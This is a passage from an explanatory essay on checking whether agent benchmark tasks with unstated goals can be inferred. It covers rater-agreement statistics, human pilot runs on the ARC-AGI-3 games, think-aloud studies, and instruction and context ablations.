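κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and

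AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

The table compares this batch with one in which the raters also disagree on ten tasks but reject about half of the total.

| | Nearly all approved | About half approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "recoverable" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "not recoverable" | 0 | 45 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
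| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The low kappa in the first batch reflects a real problem, although statisticians often call it a paradox because the raters agree nine times out of ten. Each rater rejected five tasks, and the other approved all five, so they have shown no shared ability to recognise a bad task. The high AC1 is not evidence of that ability, because two people who each rejected five tasks at random would be expected to get an AC1 of about 0.895, slightly higher than the raters' score.

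Benchmark makers run into this problem because they usually measure agreement at the end, after removing the flawed tasks. Suppose that two reviewers each approve 97% of sound tasks and reject 90% of flawed ones, and that they make mistakes independently. If half of the draft tasks are flawed, the reviewers' kappa and AC1 would both be about 0.76. If only 2% are flawed after filtering, their kappa would be about 0.33 and their AC1 about 0.93. Both values change because the mix of tasks changed, while the reviewers are exactly as accurate as before.

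It is therefore better to measure agreement on the draft tasks, before anyone has discarded any. If that is no longer possible, the benchmark maker can mix deliberately flawed tasks, such as the expense task with two drafts, into the final batch and count how many each reviewer catches.

### What near-unanimous approval is worth

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, report figures very similar to those in the example. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ by a single change. The agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For instance, a request to save an email as a draft becomes a request to "finalize" it, which could mean saving or sending it.

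Three authors first reviewed 100 pairs in each of three rounds. After each round, they met to discuss disagreements and fix the software that generates the tasks. They found broken environments, ambiguous instructions in tasks that the agent was supposed to carry out, and system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request) that hinted at the expected behaviour. These rounds probably improved the benchmark more than the statistics that followed, since each led to specific repairs.

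The three authors then rated 100 pairs from the finished benchmark. To approve a pair, a rater had to judge that the agent could complete the first version, that the second contained a genuine reason to stop, and that the system prompt was neutral. The raters knew which version was which when deciding whether to approve a pair. They approved 96%, 94% and 98% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 89 pairs. AC1 was 0.921 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.045. Liu and colleagues prefer AC1 because, they argue, kappa underestimates reliability when nearly all the ratings are the same.

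The three raters made 12 rejections (four, six and two) across 11 pairs, so one pair was rejected by two raters and the other ten by one each. The paper describes every contested pair as having a single objector, but the rejection totals and the published kappa fit only if one pair had two. If the raters had picked at random which pairs to reject, the expected AC1 would have been about 0.917. The published AC1 of 0.921 is therefore consistent with careful raters reviewing a benchmark with very few flaws, but also with raters who can't recognise the same flaws.

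A second round gives better evidence. Three people who were not authors rated 40 other pairs and approved 92.5%, 95% and 92.5% of them. All three gave the same verdict on 39 pairs, with an AC1 of 0.981 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.866. Lopsided ratings make kappa fragile, and approval was almost as lopsided as in the first round, but kappa was high because the raters objected to the same tasks. All three rejected two of the pairs, and two of them rejected a third pair.

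The result rests on three bad pairs, so its exact value deserves little weight. Still, the outsiders' majority rejected three of 40 pairs, while the authors' majority had rejected one of 100. This could be chance (a difference this large in this direction would arise about 7% of the time), or people who have spent three rounds repairing a benchmark may become a little too lenient when judging it.

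Agreement between the authors was highest for categories with clear criteria, such as tasks that need a tool the agent doesn't have, and slightly lower for ambiguous actions, such as the request to finalize an email. This is weak evidence because each category had only 12 to 14 pairs, but it fits the idea that people find it harder to judge whether wording is ambiguous than whether a tool is missing.

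A low kappa can have other causes. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) tested a search tool that finds benchmark questions on a given subject. Three people rated the relevance of each result. For broad topics, average relevance was 0.96 out of 1, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.10. Diddee and colleagues had chosen the ten topics whose results a model judge had already rated most relevant, but they attribute the disagreement mainly to raters drawing the line between "relevant" and "partially relevant" in different places. On a set of new queries, average relevance was lower, at 0.70, but kappa was still only 0.13, so lopsided ratings can't be the whole explanation. Readers need the table of individual ratings to tell these causes apart, but papers often print only the coefficient.

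### What raters disagree about

Researchers can also ask raters to sort tasks into categories, a third kind of question that falls between asking for approval and asking for a free answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, used this method for questions whose literal wording hides what the user wants to know. In their simulated town, a user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Li and colleagues wrote 25 such questions and divided them among five types of hidden need: whether someone is available, what mood they are in, whether now is a good time to approach them, what they are planning (a "latent goal"), and what they believe about someone else.

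Two graduate students who had not worked on the project sorted the 25 questions again, using written definitions of the types. They chose the same type for 17 questions (68%), with a kappa of 0.61. Kappa is close to raw agreement here because the types were about equally common. With five equally common types, chance agreement would be 0.20, and kappa would be (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.60.

Four of the eight disagreements were between mood and either availability or appropriateness, and three were between appropriateness and literal availability. For example, "Can I ask Wang Jun for a favor right now?" could be a question about whether Wang Jun is free or about whether asking would be tactful. When Li and colleagues merged mood into a broader availability category, kappa rose to 0.68. The merge loosened the definition of "the same answer" without changing how anyone had read the questions.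 Grouping free answers more coarsely has the same effect.

The annotators did much better on latent goals, agreeing in 24 cases out of 25. This is weaker evidence that people can recover hidden goals than it may seem, because the figure counts every question on which both annotators made the same decision about whether it belonged to the latent-goal type. By design, only about five of the 25 did, so most of the 24 are questions that both annotators placed outside that type. More importantly, the annotators were naming a type of need, not the need itself. Two people can agree that "what is Lin Wei up to?" is about an unspoken plan but have different plans in mind.

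Agreement may also be lower because raters are unsure and have to guess. Chang and colleagues recorded how confident their raters were, on a scale from "guess" to "certain". Alpha was 0.350 over all 150 pairs of conversations, 0.545 on the 41 pairs for which all three raters were certain, and 0.270 on the other 109. Raters had to choose one conversation even if they saw no difference, so some of the disagreement must come from random choices.

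But an alpha of 0.545 is modest. Both raters said they were certain in 176 pairwise comparisons, and in 39 of those (22%) they had chosen different conversations. For tasks with an implicit goal, confident disagreement would be the most worrying result. Scattered answers from unsure raters probably mean that the context gives too little information, but if one rater is certain the answer is Lisbon and another is certain it is Oslo, each has probably found a coherent reading and stopped looking for others. An agent could do the same.

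### Whether disagreement is noise

Researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as error, because raters skip files, misread dates and get tired, and some rules are unclear. They try to reduce it with better instructions and more raters, then settle any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The early rounds of AgentAbstain followed this approach with some success, since the discussions led to clearer criteria and better tasks.

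The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see the material. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions when it comes to subjective tasks". Zhao and colleagues add that agreement metrics are unsuitable when a dataset is meant to capture disagreement, but that paper reviewers may still ask for them and take a low value as a sign of poor data.

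For a task with an implicit goal, the second view explains persistent disagreement better, but it doesn't justify keeping the task as it is. If four people in ten still read the evidence differently after checking it again, they have found a second reasonable goal. A pass-or-fail checker can't record a six-to-four split as the answer, as a dataset of opinions can, so a checker that accepts only the majority's goal would fail an agent for inferring the same goal as 40% of competent people. The benchmark maker can accept both goals, add evidence that favours one of them, or drop the task, though dropping contested tasks also changes what the benchmark measures.

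Some of the disagreement will be plain error, and asking raters to look again can help show how much. Raters who misread a date will usually correct themselves, whereas a rater who sees a second possible interpretation will defend it. The pattern of disagreements also helps distinguish slips from unclear categories. Five types of need can be confused in ten pairings, so slips should be spread fairly widely, but seven of the eight disagreements in AURA fell on two related boundaries, which suggests that the categories overlap. The authors' objections in AgentAbstain were scattered over 11 pairs, which looks more like individual slips or flaws that only one person noticed.

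The second possibility is a good reason not to decide by majority vote. In the expense task with two drafts, two reviewers may look only at the open claim while a third checks the next tab and finds Oslo. The third reviewer would be right but outvoted. AgentAbstain reports its authors' ratings of 100 pairs. A majority rule would have removed one pair, and a unanimity rule would have removed 11. Removing all 11 might have been excessive, but the raters had explained each of their 12 rejections in a note, and those notes take very little time to read.

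Raters can also disagree because only some of them know the field. One curator in the interviews by Zhao and colleagues said that labels for building styles are much better when they come from a local person who knows the architecture. Similarly, a finance clerk might see that an incomplete claim will lapse on Friday, while a student who has never filed one might think the user only wants the form tidied up. If the clerks agree and the students don't, the task may be a sound test of office work, even though a single agreement coefficient computed over both groups would make it look ambiguous.

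### Why agreement can't detect signposting

Raters tend to agree on the goal of a signposted task because the task states it outright. Suppose that ten people name the goal in each version of the expense task. In the version with an email that orders the agent to submit the Lisbon claim, all ten say the goal is to submit it, so 100% of pairs of raters agree. In the sound version, nine say this and one thinks the user wants to sign the claim first, so 80% of pairs agree. In the version with two drafts, the raters split five and five, so 44% of pairs agree. A benchmark that required 90% agreement would keep only the signposted version. Lowering the threshold to 75% would also admit the sound version, but no threshold would admit the sound version and exclude the signposted one.

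The AURA results contain some indirect evidence of the same effect. The annotators agreed most often on latent goals and on questions about what one person believes about another, such as "does Lin Wei think Zhang Hao is free?", with 24 cases out of 25 for each. The wording of the belief questions more or less states what the user wants to know. Li and colleagues also compared an agent they had built, which infers the hidden need before it looks anything up, with one that goes straight to its tools. On a larger set of 100 questions, inferring the need first raised the score for meeting it by 0.29 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for availability questions like "where is Lin Wei?", which give no hint of the need. For belief questions the change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues explain that these questions already cue the agent to look up beliefs.

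Inference added nothing for one of the two types that people found easiest to classify. It helped most with availability, which was involved in several of the disagreements. Latent goals don't fit this pattern as well. The annotators agreed on them equally often, but adding inference lowered the score by 0.09, partly because the agent used its lookups on one person when the question concerned everyone. Two annotators and 25 questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that agreement can be high on questions whose wording reveals the need.

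Reviewers can catch signposting if someone tells them to look for it. *AgentAbstain* found system prompts that hinted at the answer by checking for neutrality, and no agreement coefficient would have revealed them. The check has to cover everything the agent can read. The leakage check in *π-Bench* covers only the opening request, so it would miss an order in the user's inbox.

Raters can also list the evidence they relied on when they name the goal. In the signposted expense task, all ten raters would cite the same email and little else. In the sound version, they would cite various combinations of the finance notice, the calendar, the receipts and the history of past claims. If most raters cite a single item, the author should reread it and ask whether an agent could pass by obeying it. People don't always know what persuaded them, so these lists are only a guide to which item to examine.

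## Trial runs with people

In a pilot run, a person who doesn't know the goal tries to complete the task with the same instruction and the same computer or game as the agent. This also tests whether the person can find the evidence for the goal. Raters usually work from evidence that someone else has gathered, even when they name the goal before seeing the answer. In the expense task, a rater might receive the finance notice, the calendar and the two receipts together, whereas an agent has to think of opening the downloads folder.

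A person trying the task doesn't see the answer first, so hindsight can't make the goal look easier to infer than it is. The checker records whether they reached the goal, so the result doesn't depend on their opinion of the task. They may also run into faults that a reader would miss, such as a receipt that won't open. The drawbacks are the cost and the constant need for new people, because anyone who has completed a task knows its goal and can't test it again.

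### How people test the ARC-AGI-3 games

The main example is *ARC-AGI-3*, the set of 135 abstract grid games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of them as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models over the internet and 55 fully private for its competition. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers received a list of the available actions and the same prompt as the models, which gives no goal beyond winning. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them.

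The testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for a 90-minute session. They earned $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished. To finish a game they had to complete every level, and the public games have six to ten levels. They had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

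The Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games. It counts 486 participants in its paper and 458 in its post about the dataset. If 486 people each came once, their fees averaged a little over $20 per attempt, or about $200 for a panel of ten, excluding any spending on staff and rooms.

Only first attempts are useful here, and they are hard to guarantee online. In the summer of 2025, more than 1,200 people played three early games online. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation did not use their results as a human baseline because some players may have practised anonymously before logging in. Persistent players eventually found the shortest possible route through a level, which does not show how hard the goal was to discover.

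The Foundation planned for ten people to try each game, and it accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it independently. It sent rejected games back to their developers. The team used each level's completion rate to find where many players stopped, then watched replays to see how they got stuck. Replays are much more useful than ratings for this because they can show the specific mistake, such as spending five minutes pushing the wrong block, where a rater may report only that the game is confusing.

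### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". Its table of the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145 ended with the player finishing the game. That is 42%. All ten testers finished the game called r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Here are six of the 25 games:

| Game | Levels | Plays | Finished | Levels completed by the ten best players |
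|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2 |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, and more than half finished in only six. At these rates, an average player who tried all 25 games would finish about 11.

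The "100%" in the claim is a percentage of games, not people. At least two people finished each of the 135 games on their first attempt, but they could be different people for each game, so the claim would be true even if no single person could finish most of the games. ARC Prize itself says that each game had a panel of around ten people, of whom at least two, and typically five or more, finished it. In the public results, 16 of the 25 games had at least five finishers, which supports "typically", although most of those panels had more than ten players.

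At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) included the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." An average person doesn't score 100% under the rules that apply to models, although most readers would take the slogan to compare an average person with a model.

Under those rules, the Foundation scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the agent used, then squaring the result. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a player who stops early gets nothing for the levels that remain. Five of the public games had exactly ten plays, so the table shows how far every tester got. The average score for those 50 plays can't be higher than about 67%, however efficiently people played the levels they completed.

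The baseline also comes only from people who succeeded, because it is roughly the median number of actions among testers who completed the level. For the last level of bp35, it is based on two people.

The 42% figure has problems that bias it in different directions. Many testers gave up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so the time limit wasn't the usual reason for failing. Moving on was often sensible, since testers had $5 at stake and other games to play, but some might have finished if they had kept trying.

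However, the Foundation counted a session as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, and it excluded people who rushed through games with little effort. If the public table follows the same definition, it omits anyone who gave up in confusion after 20 actions, even though such failures are especially likely to come from not finding the goal. The Foundation also deliberately made the public games easier than the private ones, so the completion rate for the other 110 is probably lower.

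### How much a two-person rule filters out

A rule that requires two finishers is good at removing impossible games but much less reliable for games that only a few people can finish. Let *p* be the share of the public who could finish a game on their first attempt, and *n* the number of testers. The game passes unless nobody finishes it or exactly one person does:

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

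| Share of people who can finish | Chance of passing with 10 testers | Chance of passing with 14 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% |
| 20% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

A game that half of people can finish almost always passes. For a game that one person in ten can finish, the result depends heavily on who tests it. Adding testers makes the rule more lenient, because the rule requires a fixed number of finishers rather than a fixed share. This matters for bp35 and sp80, which had 14 and 12 testers and only two finishers each. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who can finish bp35 runs from about 2% to 43%.

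Revising and retesting a failed game gives it another chance to pass. If the changes made no difference, a game that 10% of people can finish would pass the first or second test 46% of the time. This is a pessimistic case, because developers who have watched the replays will usually improve the game, but it shows why a retest needs new players and an unchanged standard.

Hard games that pass the test also look easier than they are. If 10% of people can finish a game and it passes with ten testers, 2.3 of them will have finished it on average, which suggests that 23% of people can. Testing the accepted games again with different people gives an estimate of the true share without this bias.

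The rule is reasonable for the Foundation's purpose, which is to find games that people can finish without training. Two independent finishers are strong evidence that a game isn't broken, but they don't show that most competent people could work out the goal. Under a stricter rule requiring eight people in ten to finish, only one of the 25 public games, r11l, would have passed. That rule would have rejected a lot of good games, because many of the people who didn't finish had obviously understood the goal.

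### Finding the goal and reaching it

To finish a game, a player has to work out what ends a level and then find a sequence of moves that gets there. If we ignore lucky wins,

P(finish) = P(find the goal) × P(reach the goal, having found it)

A game's completion rate doesn't measure how hard its goal is to infer. If 40% of people finish, perhaps only those 40% understood the goal and all of them then reached it easily, or perhaps everyone understood it at once and 60% got stuck on a difficult puzzle.

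Since the last term in the formula can't be more than 1, the share of people who found the goal is at least as high as the completion rate. A high completion rate is therefore good evidence that the goal is recoverable. A low rate doesn't show that it is unrecoverable, because people may have found the goal and still failed to complete the task.

Results for individual levels help distinguish an unclear goal from hard puzzles. In bp35, only two of 14 people finished, but at least ten completed six or more of the nine levels. They could hardly have done so without knowing what ends a level, because the Foundation checks automatically that random play almost never wins a level after the first. The goal of bp35 therefore looks easy to find, and most of the failures came late, when the puzzles were harder. In ka59, three of the ten players never completed the first level and two more stopped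 after it. The replays of those five players are the ones to watch for signs that they didn't know the goal.

In the five games with exactly ten plays each, 43 of the 50 plays got past the first level, 40 got past the second and 28 reached the end. The second level is more useful to look at because the designers made the first so easy that a player can win it by accident. At least 80% of these players seem to have understood the goal of the early levels, compared with 56% who finished. Harder puzzles probably explain most of the difference. But later levels also introduce new objects and rules, so a player who understands the goal of level two may still not see what level five requires.

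The number of actions a player takes is another clue. ARC Prize distinguishes exploratory actions from those that carry out a plan. It estimates the number of exploratory actions by comparing the best results from first attempts with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game. The difference measures how many extra actions it takes to learn the game, but not how many of them went into inferring the goal, because players also have to find out what the keys do and how the objects behave.

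### What players say as they play

The most direct way to separate the two is to ask people what they are thinking. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind AgentAbstain) recorded people talking aloud as they played the 25 public games. They recruited paid participants online and told them that each game's goal was unknown. Each person first had to finish a practice game within ten minutes, and then received three games with up to an hour for each. Participants were reminded to keep talking whenever they fell silent for about ten seconds.

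The resulting dataset contains 144 completed games from 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched to what the players were saying. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling. For example, it marked when each player first understood each rule of the game. The researchers checked 100 of those labels by hand and found that 97 were correct.

The recordings show several kinds of difficulty that look the same in a table of completions. A player of tu93 identified a green spot as the goal before their 14th action but reached it only after their 23rd. In lp85, a player knew where an orange and a yellow object had to go, but found that moving the yellow one also moved the orange one, and had to replan. A player of lf52 clicked repeatedly without effect because they hadn't discovered that the arrow keys worked. In cn04, a player wasn't sure how some shapes fit together, kept trying, and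 explained the connection only after completing the level. A checker would record this as an ordinary success, even though the player reached the goal before fully understanding it.

Liu and colleagues recorded 57 occasions on which a player hadn't worked out the goal of the level. The player had at least one possible goal in mind on 36 of these occasions and none on the other 21. The runs cover 1,057 completed levels, so players expressed this doubt about once every 19 levels. Players much more often failed to achieve something they were aiming for. This happened 1,002 times, about seven per game, and they recovered from 916 of these failures.

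After players understood all the main rules of a level, they still needed another 95.1 actions on average to complete it. This average covers only 228 levels, because on the rest the players hadn't said or done enough to show that they understood every rule. Still, the figures all suggest that successful players had more trouble carrying out their plans than finding the goal. Some of the 1,002 failed attempts may have been aimed at the wrong goal, so the two kinds of trouble aren't completely separate here.

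These results are seriously limited because the human data includes only completed games, so everyone in it eventually found every goal. The best evidence of an unrecoverable goal would be a person who played for an hour without working out what ends a level, and the data excludes such people. The 57 occasions therefore measure how often successful players said they were unsure, not how often people failed to find the goal. The true number of doubts is probably higher, since players also leave some thoughts unspoken.

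The study also includes runs by language models. In 119 successful runs, the models were unsure of the goal on 83 occasions and had no candidate in mind on 4 of them. People had no candidate more often, on 21 of 57 occasions. This may be partly because models write out their guesses in full, while a person with a vague hunch just tries something.

A simpler version of this method would be enough for a benchmark maker. After each run, including failed ones, the tester writes down what they think the goal was. A tester who names the goal correctly but doesn't finish has shown that it can be inferred and that the task is hard. One who finishes but can't name it may have been lucky. A failure suggests that the goal can't be inferred mainly when the tester also can't name it, and then it is worth checking whether they gave up too soon.

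### Models on the same games

When the Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. From the model scores alone, no one could have told whether the games were hard or broken. The human runs settled this, and later results confirmed the answer.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on the semi-private games by July. They also built a harness, software that manages a model's memory and tools, specifically for this kind of game. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public games with this harness, so those games are no longer much use for comparing the best systems.

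Some of the early failures came from the way the test handled memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol performed when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Eight of 11 people had already finished the game, so a benchmark maker who trusted the human runs would have been right to keep it.

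Scores rose quickly after that. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

In the most recent results, from early December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on it and 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Much smaller systems also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available model running on a single graphics processor without internet access.

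Scores this close to 100% also show that a player can find the goals of the semi-private games by playing, which matters because the Foundation hasn't published a table of human results for those games. But a claim that a benchmark's tasks are easy for people still has to be tested on people, because a model may find a goal that very few people would.

### Pilot runs on ordinary software

It is hard to find published pilot runs in which people attempt desktop, web or phone tasks with an unstated goal. Several projects have run similar trials, but in most of them the people already know the goal, or agents do the tasks instead of people.

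In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with noisy interfaces, four annotators must perform each task before they judge any agent's attempt. If the noise makes a task impossible, they report the task so the researchers can revise or exclude it. This is a good check that a task can be done, but the annotators are members of the research team and start with the task description and a list of success criteria, so they don't have to infer the goal.

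*Just Do It!?* (2025) piloted its 90 desktop tasks extensively with agents rather than people. The researchers wanted tasks that reliably lead agents to pursue a goal blindly. Running agents on the tasks tests this directly, but it can't show what a sensible person would take the goal to be.

*GUIDE* (2026) records people thinking aloud as they work in ordinary software. The researchers use the narration to label what each person intended, then test whether a model can infer this from the screen alone. The people recorded pursue their own goals, so the recordings supply the correct answers. A pilot run would also need a second person to infer those goals from the screen without hearing the narration. The human evaluators in PIRA-Bench did something similar when they inferred intents from screenshots, but they didn't have to look for the evidence or act on it.

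Before people annotate the 305 tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a contractor removes any with unclear or under-specified goals. This makes sense for a benchmark that scores each step towards a stated goal, but an ordinary quality check like this would remove the tasks that a test of goal inference needs.

Office tasks are harder to pilot than games because they don't show people when they have misunderstood the goal. A game player with the wrong idea of what ends a level sees that the level hasn't ended and tries something else, losing only a few moves. An expense portal accepts a claim for the wrong trip as readily as one for the right trip, so an office worker who misunderstands the goal fails the whole task and goes home thinking they have done it.

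A two-person rule would therefore be far too weak for office tasks. Suppose half of people submit Lisbon, which the checker accepts, in the two-draft version of the expense task, and half submit Oslo. With ten testers, at least two will submit Lisbon 99% of the time, so the ambiguous task will pass. The rule would also accept the signposted version, because everyone would complete it.

A threshold of eight out of ten works better. It would accept a task that 90% of people get right 93% of the time, and one on which people split evenly only 5% of the time. The benchmark maker should count how many testers pursued the right goal, not how many passed the checker. Applied to checker results, the threshold would discard tasks that are merely fiddly, just as it would discard nearly all of the public games. No threshold detects signposting, and neither does agreement between raters, so someone still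 has to look at which items the testers opened.

The proactive phone tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote for KnowU-Bench would suit this method. Testers could receive everything the agent receives except the user's profile. If most testers check the morning weather for the grandmother, the log contains enough evidence of that habit. In some of these tasks the right response is to do nothing, so a tester who noticed nothing would pass. On those tasks, testers would have to say what they considered doing and why they decided against it.

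How testers fail is often more informative than how many fail. If five of ten testers fail the expense task and all five submitted the Oslo claim, they have found a second reasonable goal. If instead one attached the wrong receipt, another overlooked the submit button and a third ran out of time, the goal is fine and the portal is awkward to use.

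## Removing the instruction or the context

An agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier runs can attempt the same task repeatedly, so a benchmark maker can change one part of the task and run it again. They can delete the sentence that states the goal, hide the files that point to it, or tell the agent the goal. The change in score shows how much the agent relied on that part.

### Four comparisons

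In an instruction ablation, the benchmark maker takes a complete instruction, removes the part that states the goal or makes it vague, and runs the task again. If the agent passes as often as before, it can get the goal from the rest of the instruction, from the context or from habit. If it passes less often, it needed the missing text, but a person or a better agent might not need it.

A context ablation keeps the vague instruction and removes the files, messages or history that point to the goal. If the agent still passes, the task doesn't test whether it can use that evidence. If the agent fails, it needed the evidence, but perhaps to do the work rather than to find the goal.

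The benchmark maker can also take a task with an unstated goal and add a sentence that states it. An agent that fails without the sentence but passes with it can do the work but didn't infer the goal. An agent that fails both times has trouble with execution, so its failures are poor evidence about its ability to infer.

The last comparison uses an agent that understands nothing, such as a program that presses random keys or stops immediately. Any points it earns do not require inferring the goal.

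The table applies these comparisons to three versions of the expense task: one with an email that orders the agent to submit the Lisbon claim, one with scattered clues, and one with a second open draft for Oslo. The pass rates are invented and assume the agent always succeeds once it has chosen the right goal. The receipts stay after the clues are removed, because the agent needs them to fill in the form. Without clues, the agent guesses whether to submit a claim, leave it for signature or delete it.

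| Comparison | Order in an email | Scattered clues | Two open drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal text removed | 100% → 100% | 100% → 90% | 100% → 50% |
| Clues removed | 100% → 33% | 90% → 33% | 50% → 17% |
| Goal added back | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Agent does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two open drafts, stating the goal raises the pass rate from 50% to 100%. The evidence never favoured Lisbon, so this increase doesn't show that the agent is bad at inference. Adding the goal back shows that the agent failed because it didn't know the goal, but only people can show that it could have inferred the goal from the evidence.

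The columns for the email and the scattered clues look almost the same. Removing the clues sharply lowers the agent's pass rate in both, so this comparison can't detect signposting. Restoring the clues one at a time is a sharper test. The agent passes every time with only the email, but does little better than guessing with only the finance notice or only the calendar. If a single item restores most of the score, the author should check whether that item amounts to an order.

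Removing clues one at a time works less well. If the user had repeated the order in a chat message, the agent would still pass with either the email or the chat message removed, so neither would seem to matter.

### Earlier tests with part of the input missing

Language researchers used the same idea before there were agents of this kind. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model that never sees the premise should do no better than one that always gives the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that this kind of model did significantly better on six of ten datasets. The largest relative gains came on datasets for which people had written the hypotheses, where it scored more than twice as high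 as always giving the most common answer. The writers knew which answer they were writing for, and their wording revealed it. People who write agent tasks also know the intended goal, so their wording may reveal it too.

*Shifting the Baseline* (2018) extended the test to agents that move through simulated buildings or answer questions about what they see there. In every benchmark examined, models given only the images or only the language beat the baselines used, and some beat their counterparts given both.

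Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) later showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that these tests can miss trivial patterns, because a model may fail with part of the input missing even when the complete input contains such a pattern. They built artificial datasets with patterns that no model could detect from one part of the input alone. They also found such patterns in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset. A hypothesis-only model that received some trivial patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

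An agent task can have the same flaw. An agent can't infer the goal from the message "please sort this out" alone, or from a crowded inbox alone. But if one email has the subject line "sort this out", the agent can match the phrases without understanding the message or the email.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) gives the opposite caution. It tested full models on a set of edited examples that partial-input models fail by design. The full models largely succeeded, so they were using the premise even though many of the original examples didn't require it. Similarly, an agent that passes a task with the context removed may still read the context when it is there. That distinction matters to someone studying the agent, but a benchmark maker has enough reason to revise the task either way, because passing it doesn't show that the agent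 used the evidence.

### How LHAW sorts tasks by running them

LHAW, which produced the shortened payroll task, is the most developed instruction ablation for agents. Pu and colleagues took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (simulated office work at a software company), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair), and MCP-Atlas (use of many outside tools).

A language model first divides each instruction into segments that could be removed, and labels each as a goal, a constraint, an input or context. It then gives every segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value. The segments are ranked by

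priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output filename that the checker requires exactly has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5 and a priority of 0.5. A detail that appears elsewhere in the instruction has a guessability of 1, so its priority is 0.

This ranking suits Pu and colleagues, who want tasks in which the agent has to ask a question. The segments in the middle are better for someone who wants recoverable goals. Nobody can work out a goal with a guessability of 0, and one with a guessability of 1 requires hardly any inference.

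The pipeline then deletes one or two segments or replaces them with vaguer or more generic wording. One task specifies "skyblue (#87CEEB)" for spreadsheet headers. Deleting the colour leaves only an instruction to change the background colour, while the vague version specifies "a specific shade of blue" and the generic version "an appropriate color". Deletion can visibly damage the instruction. When the pipeline deleted "horizontally centered" from the same task, the remaining text was "make sure all cell values are in their cells".

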